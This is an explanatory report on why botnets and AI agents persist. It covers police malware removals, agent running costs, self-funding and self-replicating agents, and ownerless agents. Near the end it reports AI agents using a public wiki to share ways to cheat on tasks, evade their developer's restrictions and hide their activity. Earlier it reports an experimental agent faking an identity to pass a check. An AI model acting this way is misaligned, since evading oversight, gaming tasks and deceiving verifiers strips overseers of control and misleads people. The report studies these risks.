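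The customers were often confused. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their PC, which can't clean an infected camera. But around 40% of those in quarantine disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only the email. People can end an infection without understanding it if they have a reason to keep trying things.

Quarantining infected customers can lose a provider business. Of 137 quarantined customers, 22 said they couldn't work and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Quarantine mainly protects people who aren't the provider's customers, which may be why few providers use it. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* likewise concludes that quarantine works but is costly. A law that made providers responsible for infections they knew about would give them more reason to quarantine customers. Such a law would probably achieve less against malware that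 survives a restart, because customers couldn't remove it by unplugging the device.

### How police removed Emotet

The other approach is to send a removal command to the infected machine without going through its owner. Police in several countries removed Emotet this way, a program that spread by email and let criminals install other malware on the computers it infected.

According to *Gefangen im Netz*, slides by the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram (2022), the case began when German police learned of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware. Its operators had mistakenly left its activity logs open for anyone to read, and the logs pointed to a machine in Germany. Prosecutors got permission to monitor that machine. It was a dead end, but police analysis of the malware led them to many more servers.

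Those servers were in different countries, and no single police force could seize them all. Investigators from Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Ukraine and Lithuania met regularly through Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The German prosecutors needed help from the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, and wrote their formal requests with officials there so that each request would be valid under local law. A new Dutch law, for example, let police hack into computers.

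Emotet's servers kept changing, so an order that listed particular machines would soon have been out of date. The Germans used what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which let police both seize equipment and use technical tools, and covered servers they had yet to discover.

On 26 January 2021 the police forces took over the network together. They replaced Emotet with their own file on the servers they controlled. Infected computers regularly downloaded updates from those servers, so they fetched the police file automatically. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file stopped the operators from communicating with the computers but didn't remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

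German police then passed the addresses of infected machines to national response teams, which could alert the owners through their internet providers. The file also contained a timer. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that the timer shut Emotet down at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock, and prevented it from starting again. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) explains that the removal deleted the settings and services that launched Emotet but left other files behind. Bertram says the original program stayed on the computer in quarantine.

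The number of machines this reached is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice reported 1.6 million infected computers, and SecurityWeek wrote that roughly one million received the removal update. Bertram gives a figure of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers set up to collect evidence. The largest number covers nearly ten months, so it includes computers that owners had already cleaned. The smallest comes from the prosecutors who ran the case and is probably the safest minimum for the number of machines under police control. WaterISAC noted some doubt about whether the April removal applied to computers in the United States.

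Emotet was back by November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown, as The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported. Its operators didn't need the old hosts because they installed a new version through TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived its own takedown attempt. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point had counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims since that attempt.

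Emotet was slow to rebuild, and Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* shows few infected machines before the middle of January 2022. By March, it had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries since November 2021, according to The Hacker News (2022), still far fewer than the old botnet even allowing for the shorter period. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* describes how Emotet went quiet again that July and resumed in early November. The police had cleaned up many computers and stopped Emotet for most of a year, but people who still had the skills and the software could start again with different computers.

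### PlugX and other removals

PlugX was closer to Conficker, because its operators had lost interest in the copies that police later removed. Those copies spread on USB sticks. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, took over the internet address that infected machines were still contacting, for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted Sekoia's server on a typical day, and about 2.5 million over six months.

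PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent this command to every machine that contacted it, but that would have meant changing computers in some 170 countries without permission, so it offered to let each country's authorities decide. France began in July 2024, when officials estimated that around 3,000 machines there were infected. In the United States, the FBI tested the command and then, starting in August, obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It arranged for internet providers to tell the owners.

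Those two countries account for only a small part of the machines that were contacting Sekoia. The command also had no effect on computers that never went online or USB sticks that weren't plugged in, and either can reinfect a cleaned computer with PlugX.

Authorities have also removed malware other than PlugX this way. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, a botnet much like Emotet, and sent a removal program to infected computers, of which the FBI had identified more than 700,000. Researchers saw new versions of Qakbot that December. Also that December, the FBI deleted malware linked to Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American home and office routers, many of them too old to get security updates. It changed settings to keep the hackers out, but a restart, such as after a power cut, undid the change and left the router exposed again unless its owner had taken other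 steps.

The 2026 operations against infected TV boxes mainly targeted domains and control servers, but Google could also disable some apps through Play Protect without a police case.

### Consent, damage and jurisdiction

The owners of these computers had not agreed to let the police change them. Supporters of remote removal reply that the owners hadn't agreed to the malware either, and that nearly all of them would want it gone. By the informed-removal test, the second claim is a reasonable guess, but it is made on the owners' behalf by someone else, and it wouldn't justify removing software from a willing host. A court can at least limit what the police do based on that guess. The U.S. Department of Justice said the Emotet operation extended only to what Emotet's operators had installed, not to the owners' own information.

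The guess is weakest where removal might break something. A factory that has knowingly left Conficker alone would not want the police to remove it without warning. Testing the command beforehand reduces the risk, as does using a deletion function already in the malware. The most delicate industrial computers also tend to have no internet connection, so the command can't reach them. In rare cases a machine may still fail, so a government that deletes software from thousands of computers ought to say in advance who will pay for repairs.

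Leaving an infected computer alone also does damage, though to other people. It may attack a hospital or send fraudulent email for years without its owner noticing. If a removal command fails on one machine in 10,000, most people would probably accept that risk to stop a botnet that spreads ransomware. They might well refuse the same risk for a worm with no operator and no harmful function, and would be right to ask for stronger evidence.

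Jurisdiction is harder to deal with. A court in Pennsylvania can authorise changes to American computers, but not to a laptop in Nigeria. With Emotet, police put a file on servers in their own countries, and infected computers elsewhere downloaded it. This reached many machines quickly, but governments that weren't asked might object, especially if a rival power did the same. With PlugX, Sekoia asked governments first, which respected borders but left most of the machines infected.

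The law can be unclear even inside one country. Some German commentators thought the federal police had exceeded their powers in the Emotet case. A 2026 bill before the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, would settle the matter by letting federal police redirect internet traffic and read, delete or alter data on computers involved in an attack. The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving several agencies overlapping powers without binding rules on how they should agree. Explicit rules are better than a power that police have to piece together from laws about seizing equipment. But police who can delete a botnet from a stranger's computer could also delete other things, so it is important that a judge approve each use and that there be a public account of it afterwards.

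### The two kinds compared

The table applies to hosts, so a botnet with an active operator and neglectful owners belongs in the right-hand column. Its operator is a willing participant and has to be stopped separately, by arrest or loss of income. Otherwise the botnet may well return, as Emotet did.

| | Willing persistence | Persistence by neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a host leaves | The host controller, in response to pay, costs, law or argument | Often nobody, until a provider, a software company or the police step in |
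| Speed | Minutes for a change in power prices, weeks for a bank account, years for a new law or a substitute | Days under quarantine; months of preparation for a remote removal that then runs in hours; decades if everyone waits |
| Opposition | Participants move abroad, hide, or find another source of income | Owners rarely resist, though some resent losing their connection; an active operator fights back |
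| Risk of return | High while people still want the system, since anyone with the software can restart it | High while the weakness is still there or the operator is free; low once devices are secure |
| What remains | The cheapest hosts, the most committed volunteers and saved copies of the software | Offline machines, infected USB sticks, computers in countries that took no part, and any other malware on the cleaned ones |

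## AI agents that owners, customers or supporters pay for

An AI agent is harder to overlook than an infected router, because nearly everything it does requires a call to a language model, and somebody has to pay for each call. The agent stops if the money runs out, so it needs someone willing to keep paying. This is usually its owner or a technology company that hopes to win customers, though in principle it could be people who buy the agent's work. A few agents and chatbots have also lasted because people speculated on them or grew fond of them.

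### What an agent costs to run

Model providers charge by the *token*, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. They charge for both input and output, and agents send the model a lot of input.

OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025, lets people run an agent on their own computer and give it jobs through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the agent keeps its memory in text files, including one that describes the user, one that sets rules for the agent's behaviour, and one that sets when it wakes up to look for something to do. These wake-ups, or heartbeats, cost money even when nothing has happened, because each one sends the whole memory to the model again (*Who is OpenClaw for?* calls most of the tokens sent this way "pure overhead").

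An agent that runs a check twice an hour makes 1,440 checks in a 30-day month. These cost $14.40 at one cent each, or $144 at ten cents each, before the agent has done any work. One user's agent spent $18.75 overnight checking whether it was daytime, according to Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* (2026).

The server is cheap compared with the model calls. ClawBeat's *Managed OpenClaw Costs $55/Month, Self-Hosting Costs $6* (2026) puts a small rented server at $6 to $10 a month and model calls at another $20 to $80. People who want to avoid about 40 hours of setup and upkeep can pay a company $55 a month to host the agent, with model calls still extra. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported similar server prices from Yuan Guoxing, a Chinese tech blogger. A cheap Chinese model added only $4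 to $12 a month, but Yuan thought that was barely enough to keep an agent running. Doing real work cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day (ten yuan is about $1.40).

Switching models can change an agent's running costs more than anything else. When an analyst at the research company Forrester sent an OpenClaw agent's requests to the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 instead of an Anthropic model, costs fell by a factor of about 20 (Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*).

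Failed attempts also cost money. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw completed 42% of a set of test errands and another agent, Fo, completed 71%. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, OpenClaw's owner pays for about 2.4 attempts per completed errand. Some of those failures came from missing tools, so an installation with those tools would probably waste less money.

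Agents that can spend money also waste it on other people's products. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a client's money to spend on information for financial decisions. Nine fell for a seller's trap at least once, most often by paying twice or paying more than the list price. The researchers estimated that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21 of every $100 and GPT-6 Luna about $71. These figures count every failed payment task as a total loss and include simulated sellers set up to cheat, so agents dealing with honest sellers should do better.

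### Who pays in 2026

Most people who use an agent don't host it themselves. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

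Meta pays for much of Muse's use. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026) describes a free tier of about 100 million tokens a week, with paid tiers above it, and says users have to enter a payment card when they sign up. Even if a million tokens cost Meta only ten cents, someone who used all of the free allowance every week would cost it about $520 a year. Meta presumably accepts this because it expects enough people to start paying. A smaller company may not be able to wait for that. Instinct, a start-up with a rival agent, was reportedly so short of computing power in September that it might need to raise more money, according to ClawBeat's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* (2026).

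Muse runs on Meta's machines, so Meta and the user are both host controllers, and either can end an agent. If Meta closed the service, users couldn't keep their agents, even if ten million of them wanted to. These are by far the most widely used personal agents, but they are easy to shut down.

OpenClaw has no such single switch, because its owners run it on their own computers and rented servers. But they mostly depend on a few model providers. Until April 2026, many ran their agents on an ordinary $20-a-month Claude subscription. Anthropic then stopped flat-rate subscriptions from working with OpenClaw and similar tools, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. Owners could still use Claude, but they had to pay by usage. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". An agent that runs day and night can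 use far more tokens than a person chatting, so Anthropic had been losing money on its heaviest users, or at least giving them capacity it wanted for others.

Some people can ignore an agent's cost because they don't pay it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works for OpenAI, said he had used about $10 million worth of tokens in a month, according to *Le créateur d'OpenClaw a déclaré avoir brûlé 10 millions de dollars*. Investors paid, and he acknowledged that much of the use produced nothing concrete. When someone else pays, heavy spending is poor evidence that an agent is worth its cost.

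### Did the cost drive OpenClaw's users away?

OpenClaw was very popular in China in early 2026, when fans talked of "raising a lobster" (after the program's logo) and Tencent and Baidu held events to help people install it. Global Voices reports that many lost their enthusiasm in less than a month because they found the agent too time-consuming, difficult and expensive. Some beginners paid someone to remove it. By September, the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026).

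Users left OpenClaw over security as well as price. Chinese authorities had warned about security, and many users switched to versions from Chinese companies that they thought were safer. Someone who moved from OpenClaw to Tencent's agent would drop out of the OpenClaw count but still be running an agent.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that costs bothered people. The researchers used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own experience of OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. They classified each post by what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. Writers were satisfied in 35.3% of posts about how the agent tracked and used up resources, the lowest share for any of the 18 parts, compared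 with 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its tasks.

People who complain on Reddit may not have cancelled, and people who are content with their bill have little reason to post about it. The data also end only three weeks after Anthropic changed its pricing.

*OpenClaw Rise and Fall* blames OpenClaw's decline largely on that change. It estimates that 135,000 installations were running at the time and argues that the program had looked like a bargain only because Anthropic undercharged. But owners could keep the agent and change the model, as the Forrester analyst did. A 20-fold saving would cut a $400 monthly bill to $20.

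Cost and unreliability probably combined to make some users quit. In *AI agents are slot machines*, a user reports spending €2,000 on OpenClaw in a week and complains that every update broke something. He also admits that about half of what he was doing wasn't productive and that he was "pulling the lever to see what would come up". People will pay for that kind of fun for a while, but it's a weaker reason to stay than useful work. High bills most likely drove out some of the people who were only experimenting and pushed more committed users towards cheaper models.

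### The Self-Sovereign Agent paper

An agent wouldn't depend on its owner's patience if it could earn its own keep. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what this would take. By a "self-sovereign" agent they mean one that pays for its own operation, works without human help, can move or copy itself to other machines and can adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels on the way there:

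| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks with a person's money and accounts | That person closes the program or cancels its access |
| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Its hosting provider shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other hosts | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
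| 4 | Change its own methods and code when conditions change | The same, but defenders have to keep up with the changes |

Nearly all agents in 2026 are at level 1. A *self-funding agent*, meaning one whose own income covers the cost of keeping it running, has reached level 2. The test for this is the break-even condition, which says that over some period such as a month

expected income ≥ model calls + tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts.

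For level 3, Qu and colleagues add a replication condition:

rate at which new copies start > rate at which copies are taken down.

Suppose 100 copies are running, and each week they start ten new ones and defenders remove five. There will be 105 after a week, and at that rate the number doubles in about 14 weeks. If defenders instead remove 12 a week for every 100 running, the population shrinks by 2% a week. Worms have a similar threshold, and die out once cleaning outpaces infection. Unlike a worm, which spreads for free, a self-funding agent has to pay for each copy's computer and model calls.

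The paper also considers who would get the profits. Each copy could keep its own earnings, which would leave the developer with neither income nor control. Or all the copies could share one wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, because they give somebody a reason to build the agent. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop the copies by taking the money out. If police can find whoever receives the money, they have a person to charge.

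### A break-even example

An agent that does small freelance jobs might pay $8 a month for a server and $30 a month for the model calls it makes while looking for work, so its fixed costs would be $38 a month. Each attempt at a job would cost another $4 in model calls and tools. The agent would receive $20 after transaction fees if the customer accepted the work, and nothing if the customer rejected it.

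If the customer accepts a share s of the jobs, the agent gains an average of 20s − 4 dollars per attempt. It therefore needs at least a fifth of its work to be accepted before it gains anything from trying. After n attempts in a month, it breaks even when

n × (20s − 4) ≥ 38.

The Remote Labor Index offers some realistic values of s. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Qu and colleagues were doubtful about earning power partly because the best agent had managed only 2.5% when the index was introduced in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Applied to the example, those scores give very different results:

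| Share of jobs accepted | Average income per attempt | Average gain per attempt | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.50 | −$3.50 | Impossible |
| 21% | $4.20 | $0.20 | 190 a month |
| 41.3% | $8.26 | $4.26 | 9 a month |

If customers accept 2.5% of its work, the agent loses more money the more jobs it attempts. At 21%, it can just cover its costs if it finds six jobs a day. At 41.3%, it needs only nine attempts a month, about four of which customers would accept. Poor work was a good reason for doubt when the paper came out in April, but it is a much weaker one now.

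The example also shows how the paper's two conditions depend on each other. An agent that only breaks even can't afford to copy itself. An agent that made 20 attempts a month and had 41.3% accepted would clear about $47 a month. If a copy cost $94 to set up, including its running costs until its first payment, each agent could start one every two months. The population would then grow only if fewer than half of the copies disappeared each month, whether because they ran out of money or because defenders took them down. If the copies competed for the same customers and each got only nine jobs a month to attempt, each would have a monthly surplus of 34 cents and they would almost stop multiplying.

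### Why finishing a job isn't the same as making a profit

In the Remote Labor Index, each agent gets a project that a customer has already specified. A self-funding agent would have to find a customer, persuade them to hire a program that nobody is responsible for, and collect the money. Freelance platforms and banks usually ask for a legal identity, which is why Qu and colleagues expect such agents to use cryptocurrency. But cryptocurrency "lacks significant traction in the payments sector" (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026), so many customers wouldn't be able or willing to pay that way.

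Competition would be an even bigger problem. If an agent can earn $20 for work that costs it $4 to attempt, another agent can offer to do it for $15. With 41.3% of jobs accepted, the price could fall to about $9.70 before attempts lost money on average, and that price would leave nothing to pay for the server. The customer could also give the job directly to the same model. Cheaper models would lower costs for the agent's competitors and customers as much as for the agent.

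High sales don't guarantee high profits either. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models ran a simulated coffee roaster for 90 days. GPT-6 Astra sold about $45,800 of coffee on average and Claude Sonnet 5.5 sold $35,600, but Claude made more profit, about $15,900 compared with $14,400. Claude's model calls also cost less, $42 compared with $116. A real business might not do as well, because the simulated market was small and the roasters didn't have to prove who they were or convince a stranger to buy from a machine.

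Qu and colleagues answer that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time, because one kind of work that reliably pays is enough and savings can cover the bad months. An average score across many kinds of freelance work could therefore understate what a selective agent can earn. Their own examples of income are modest, though. One agent reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned around $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running it around the clock would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of a $200 income for everything else. Income from the posts might also soon fall if readers tire of them.

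### Agents that have tried to pay their own way

The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, launched on 25 December 2024 by a team at Phala Network, a company that runs a marketplace for computing. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed it for several months and interviewed two of its developers. Each agent created its own *memecoin*, promoted it on the social network X, and used the money from buyers to rent computing from Phala's network. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency with no product behind it, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. If an agent's coin reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could create children with slightly altered settings. If it failed to do so in time (two weeks, for example), it was supposed to shut itself down.

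The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 were gone. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin valued at $1.1 million in total. The agent couldn't turn that $1.1 million into spending money, because selling a large amount of the coin would make its price fall sharply.

The descendants soon ran into trouble. Traders' programs monitored the parents' public wallets and bought up each child's new coin the moment it appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The developers first changed the software so that a parent tried seven launches at once and kept the one with the least interference. After genuine buyers complained, the developers changed it again so that a parent tried one coin at a time, dropped any whose early buying looked suspicious, and published a coin's address only once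 the buying looked genuine. The agents were meant to look after themselves, but people rescued them more than once. The developers also had a kill switch, and X could have closed the agents' accounts at any time.

Spore.fun's income came from speculators. The agents sold no useful service, and people who bought coins mostly hoped to resell them for more. This support can vanish in days, as it did for the descendants that died, but a lucky agent may not need it for long. If the surviving agent spent $1,000 a month and its savings kept their value, it could run for nine and a half years with no further income. An agent with a large enough windfall can lose money every month and still outlast most companies, which the break-even condition doesn't capture.

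Truth Terminal, an earlier chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, also benefited financially from attention. It received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a memecoin associated with it was worth $1 billion at its peak, according to Hu and Rong.

Automaton, an AI agent announced in February 2026, was meant to cover its own costs by selling services. Its developer, known as Sigil, said it would also improve and copy itself. BestHub's *Automaton*, a promotional account, claims that an agent can rent a server, buy model calls and register a web address without a human account, paying with cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. It also claims that more than 18,000 agents registered within days.

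Registrations don't show that agents earn income, and they may not be a reliable count of agents either. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within three days of its launch in January 2026. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), security researchers then found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 accounts each, and that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

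Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly told Sigil that the project was a mistake. "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing", he wrote, as ForkLog reported. He meant that the less often people correct an AI, the further it can drift from what they want. He thought the result for now would be "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems.

Buterin's objection seems right about the agents that have made money so far. Sigil's side could reply that income is a form of feedback, because customers won't keep paying for something useless. That is a decent answer for an agent whose customers know what they are buying, but not for one funded by speculation, since Spore.fun's survivor made a lot of money without solving anyone's problem. It is weaker still for fraud, where people pay because they have been misled. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent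 that adjusts its methods to maximise income could turn to spam or scams because they pay better.

Agents that sell ordinary services have found few buyers. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks in the summer of 2026 from agents on a platform called iLands. Most asked to be paid for articles or other small jobs. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform, and that its advertised service had received no orders in 26 days. Tangermann pointed out that anyone who wanted an AI-written article could get one from ChatGPT for free.

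Yun's email also said that every action drained its token budget, so it had to find work to survive. Yun's profile picture looks like a child. But the budget is internal to iLands, which presumably decides what happens when the budget runs out and could top it up at any time. Someone who sends $20 to save Yun may well be doing so under a false impression. The informed-removal test is about hosts, but it can be extended to donors, and a donor who would ask for the money back after learning how iLands works doesn't really count as a supporter.

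An experiment with simulated websites, email and a bitcoin wallet went no better. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens and that every $100 they earned would buy a million more. Muse gives away a hundred times that many every week. Neither agent earned anything. The one that started with only 10,000 tokens gave up on most ideas as too expensive and refused to cheat. The other, which started with a million, invented a name, date of birth and address to get past an identity check, then submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, which it did not receive. Both concluded early that their world was simulated, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in the real one. Their failure to earn money is at least consistent with what happened to Yun.

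### AIs that people keep out of attachment

Some people want a particular AI to continue because they like it, whether or not it earns anything. The largest campaign of this kind concerned GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign. OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day.

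Those users were willing, and many of them were paying, but they weren't host controllers, because GPT-4o ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI never published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it elsewhere. The users could only complain or threaten to cancel, which worked while there were enough of them to matter. Fans of a model with downloadable weights are in a much stronger position, because one person with a copy and a powerful enough computer can keep it running, much as one BitTorrent seeder can keep a rare file available.

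People can also try to save a chatbot's personality without saving the model. They keep the instructions that shaped it, along with old conversations, and paste them into another company's model. Some post the text online so that others can talk to the same character. The character may sound different on the new model, and only its users can judge whether the likeness is good enough. OpenClaw makes the move easier because the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, small enough to email.

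A personality saved this way doesn't depend on any one company. If a provider withdraws a model or blocks the character, its fans can take their files to a competitor or run an open model at home. But the character spreads only if people copy it themselves, and it stops running when they lose interest and stop paying. The files may remain on a disk for years, and anyone who finds them can start the character again.

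In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine a more permanent arrangement, in which an agent with its own money carries out a dead person's wishes. In this design experiment, volunteers draft instructions and test them in a simulation, and no agent of a real dead person exists. One participant from a Chinese family that honours its ancestors liked the idea of grandchildren sending the agent cryptocurrency, because "that isn't a deposit — that's an offering". The agent could spend this money on computing.

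Services that imitate the dead already exist, but they last only as long as a company pays for the server. Hu and Long's agent would instead run on the returns from an endowment that anyone could add to. An agent that costs $60 a month needs $720 a year, so $18,000 invested at 4% would cover it indefinitely if prices didn't rise. The agent would then keep running even if the family stopped sending money or forgot about it.

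## AI agents left running or installed without consent

Hu and Long's endowed agent would be designed to outlive its owner, but an ordinary office agent can also keep running by accident after its owner leaves. For example, someone in sales might set one up to answer routine emails, give it a password to the customer database, charge its model calls to a company card, and then leave for another job. The agent would still run twice an hour, and whoever takes over the inbox may assume that a colleague is looking after it.

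If the company would switch the agent off after finding it, the agent persists through neglect, like the idle servers that Koomey and Taylor counted. Unlike an idle server, a forgotten agent keeps acting on its last instructions. It might quote customers two-year-old prices, or send a weekly sales report to somebody who now works for a competitor.

### Forgotten company agents and exposed installations

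Removing such an agent properly also means cancelling its *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. If the company deletes the agent but leaves its database password valid, anyone who has copied the password can still get in. If it cancels the password but overlooks the agent, the agent can't do its job but keeps incurring charges for model calls. The company may make either mistake because the people who manage passwords don't know the agent exists, or because the people who remember it don't know which passwords it had.

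Somebody still gets a bill for a forgotten agent. Cheaper models make agents more affordable, but also easier to forget, because a small bill attracts less attention. At one cent a check, an agent with nothing to do costs $14.40 a month, which few accounts departments would query. At ten cents a check it costs $144, and somebody may well ask what the charge is for.

Suppliers probably disable some forgotten agents without meaning to. When Anthropic stopped its flat-rate subscriptions from working with OpenClaw, an agent whose owner had forgotten it presumably lost access to its model. The program may still have been running on its server, but it could no longer do anything. An expired bank card has much the same effect. Conficker needed neither a card nor a supplier, which is one reason to expect ordinary forgotten agents to die out faster than it did.

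How much faster is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a cleanup rate for forgotten company agents, or for *exposed* OpenClaw installations, which are copies that strangers can connect to over the internet. Researchers can find exposed installations by scanning, but they can't tell from a scan whether the owner wants the agent there. An installation that someone set up carelessly but uses every day looks the same as one that its owner forgot about in February. An old version number doesn't prove neglect either, because a keen user may put off an update for fear of breaking something.

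Comparing the totals from two scans wouldn't give the cleanup rate either, because the second total includes new installations. Suppose one scan found 10,000 exposed installations in March and another found 9,000 in June. If only 4,000 of the June installations were also there in March, then 6,000 were gone and 5,000 were new, which is a cleanup rate of about 26% a month. If 8,500 were there both times, the rate was only about 5% a month.

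To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow individual installations, and changing addresses would make this difficult, as they did for the people who counted Conficker infections. An agent also disappears from the scan if its owner puts it behind a firewall, even though it is still running, so part of any measured decline would reflect better security rather than removal.

### When the owner dies or loses the keys

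An agent with its own money doesn't depend on a bank card that can expire. Hu and Fangting (2026) consider what happens to such an agent when nobody is left to supervise it in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. They call the unsupervised agent "feralized", after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild.

In their account, the owner sets up an agent on a blockchain to earn money, such as by trading. The agent has a wallet, pays for its own computing and model calls, and sends the owner what is left. Then the owner dies or loses the secret phrase that controls the agent. The owner could also be a DAO, an organisation whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain, and the members might stop voting. The blockchain doesn't register any of this, so the agent keeps paying its bills from the wallet, perhaps for years if it has savings like those of Spore.fun's survivor. If the money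 runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone who refills the wallet can restart it, even decades later.

The paper is speculative design, meaning that Hu and Fangting invent an object from a possible future to find problems with it. Several parts of the technology exist now. Developers can't recall a program once they publish it on Ethereum, a standard called ERC-8004 gives agents an identity on the blockchain, and some chips can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who set it up can't extract them. Spore.fun's agents have already paid for computing from their own wallets. The large population of ownerless agents is fictional, as is the paper's centrepiece, a draft Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir.

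Under the imaginary standard, a registry records the owner's death and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. Hu and Fangting then attack their own rules, with language models helping to play both sides. In their scenarios, criminals bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead and take over her agents, and others hide a real death to keep collecting the profits. An heir to a valuable agent might also have a reason to kill its owner.

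The defenders respond with more witnesses, waiting periods and identity checks, which bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and names an invented human as its heir, so its owner exists only on paper and the agent controls itself.

This is useful for finding holes in a rule before anyone adopts it, but it isn't evidence of how often agents will lose their owners or what they would do afterwards. Hu and Fangting expect an unsupervised agent to drift towards whatever keeps it funded. They point to Spore.fun, where agents' views diverged after exposure to social media, but people were still looking after those agents.

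The paper's claim that nobody can shut down such an agent also seems too strong. The part on the blockchain is hard to stop. In 2016, halting a single program called The DAO took a disputed change to all of Ethereum. But the agent also has to buy computing and model calls, and sellers can refuse. The paper mentions that companies issuing dollar-pegged cryptocurrencies could freeze an agent's money. Refilling the wallet in 30 years also would not bring back a language model that nobody runs any more.

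The host controllers here are the companies that rent out the computing, and they are being paid. A company that learned the owner was dead and was happy to keep taking the money would be a willing host, even though the agent had been abandoned. A company that would cut the agent off if it knew is hosting it through neglect. Sealed hardware makes this neglect more likely to last, because the company can't see what it is hosting.

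Hu and Fangting also draw on animal law, which holds owners liable for harm done by their domestic animals but holds nobody liable for harm done by feral ones. Many places make it a crime to abandon an animal. A similar duty on an agent's owner to name a successor, or to set a date for the agent to stop, would be much easier to enforce before the owner dies than after.

### The wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board

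In the spring of 2026, a group of agents went unsupervised even though the company running them was doing well. They had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that was open to public editing but had few remaining users. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which exchanged ways to cheat on their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

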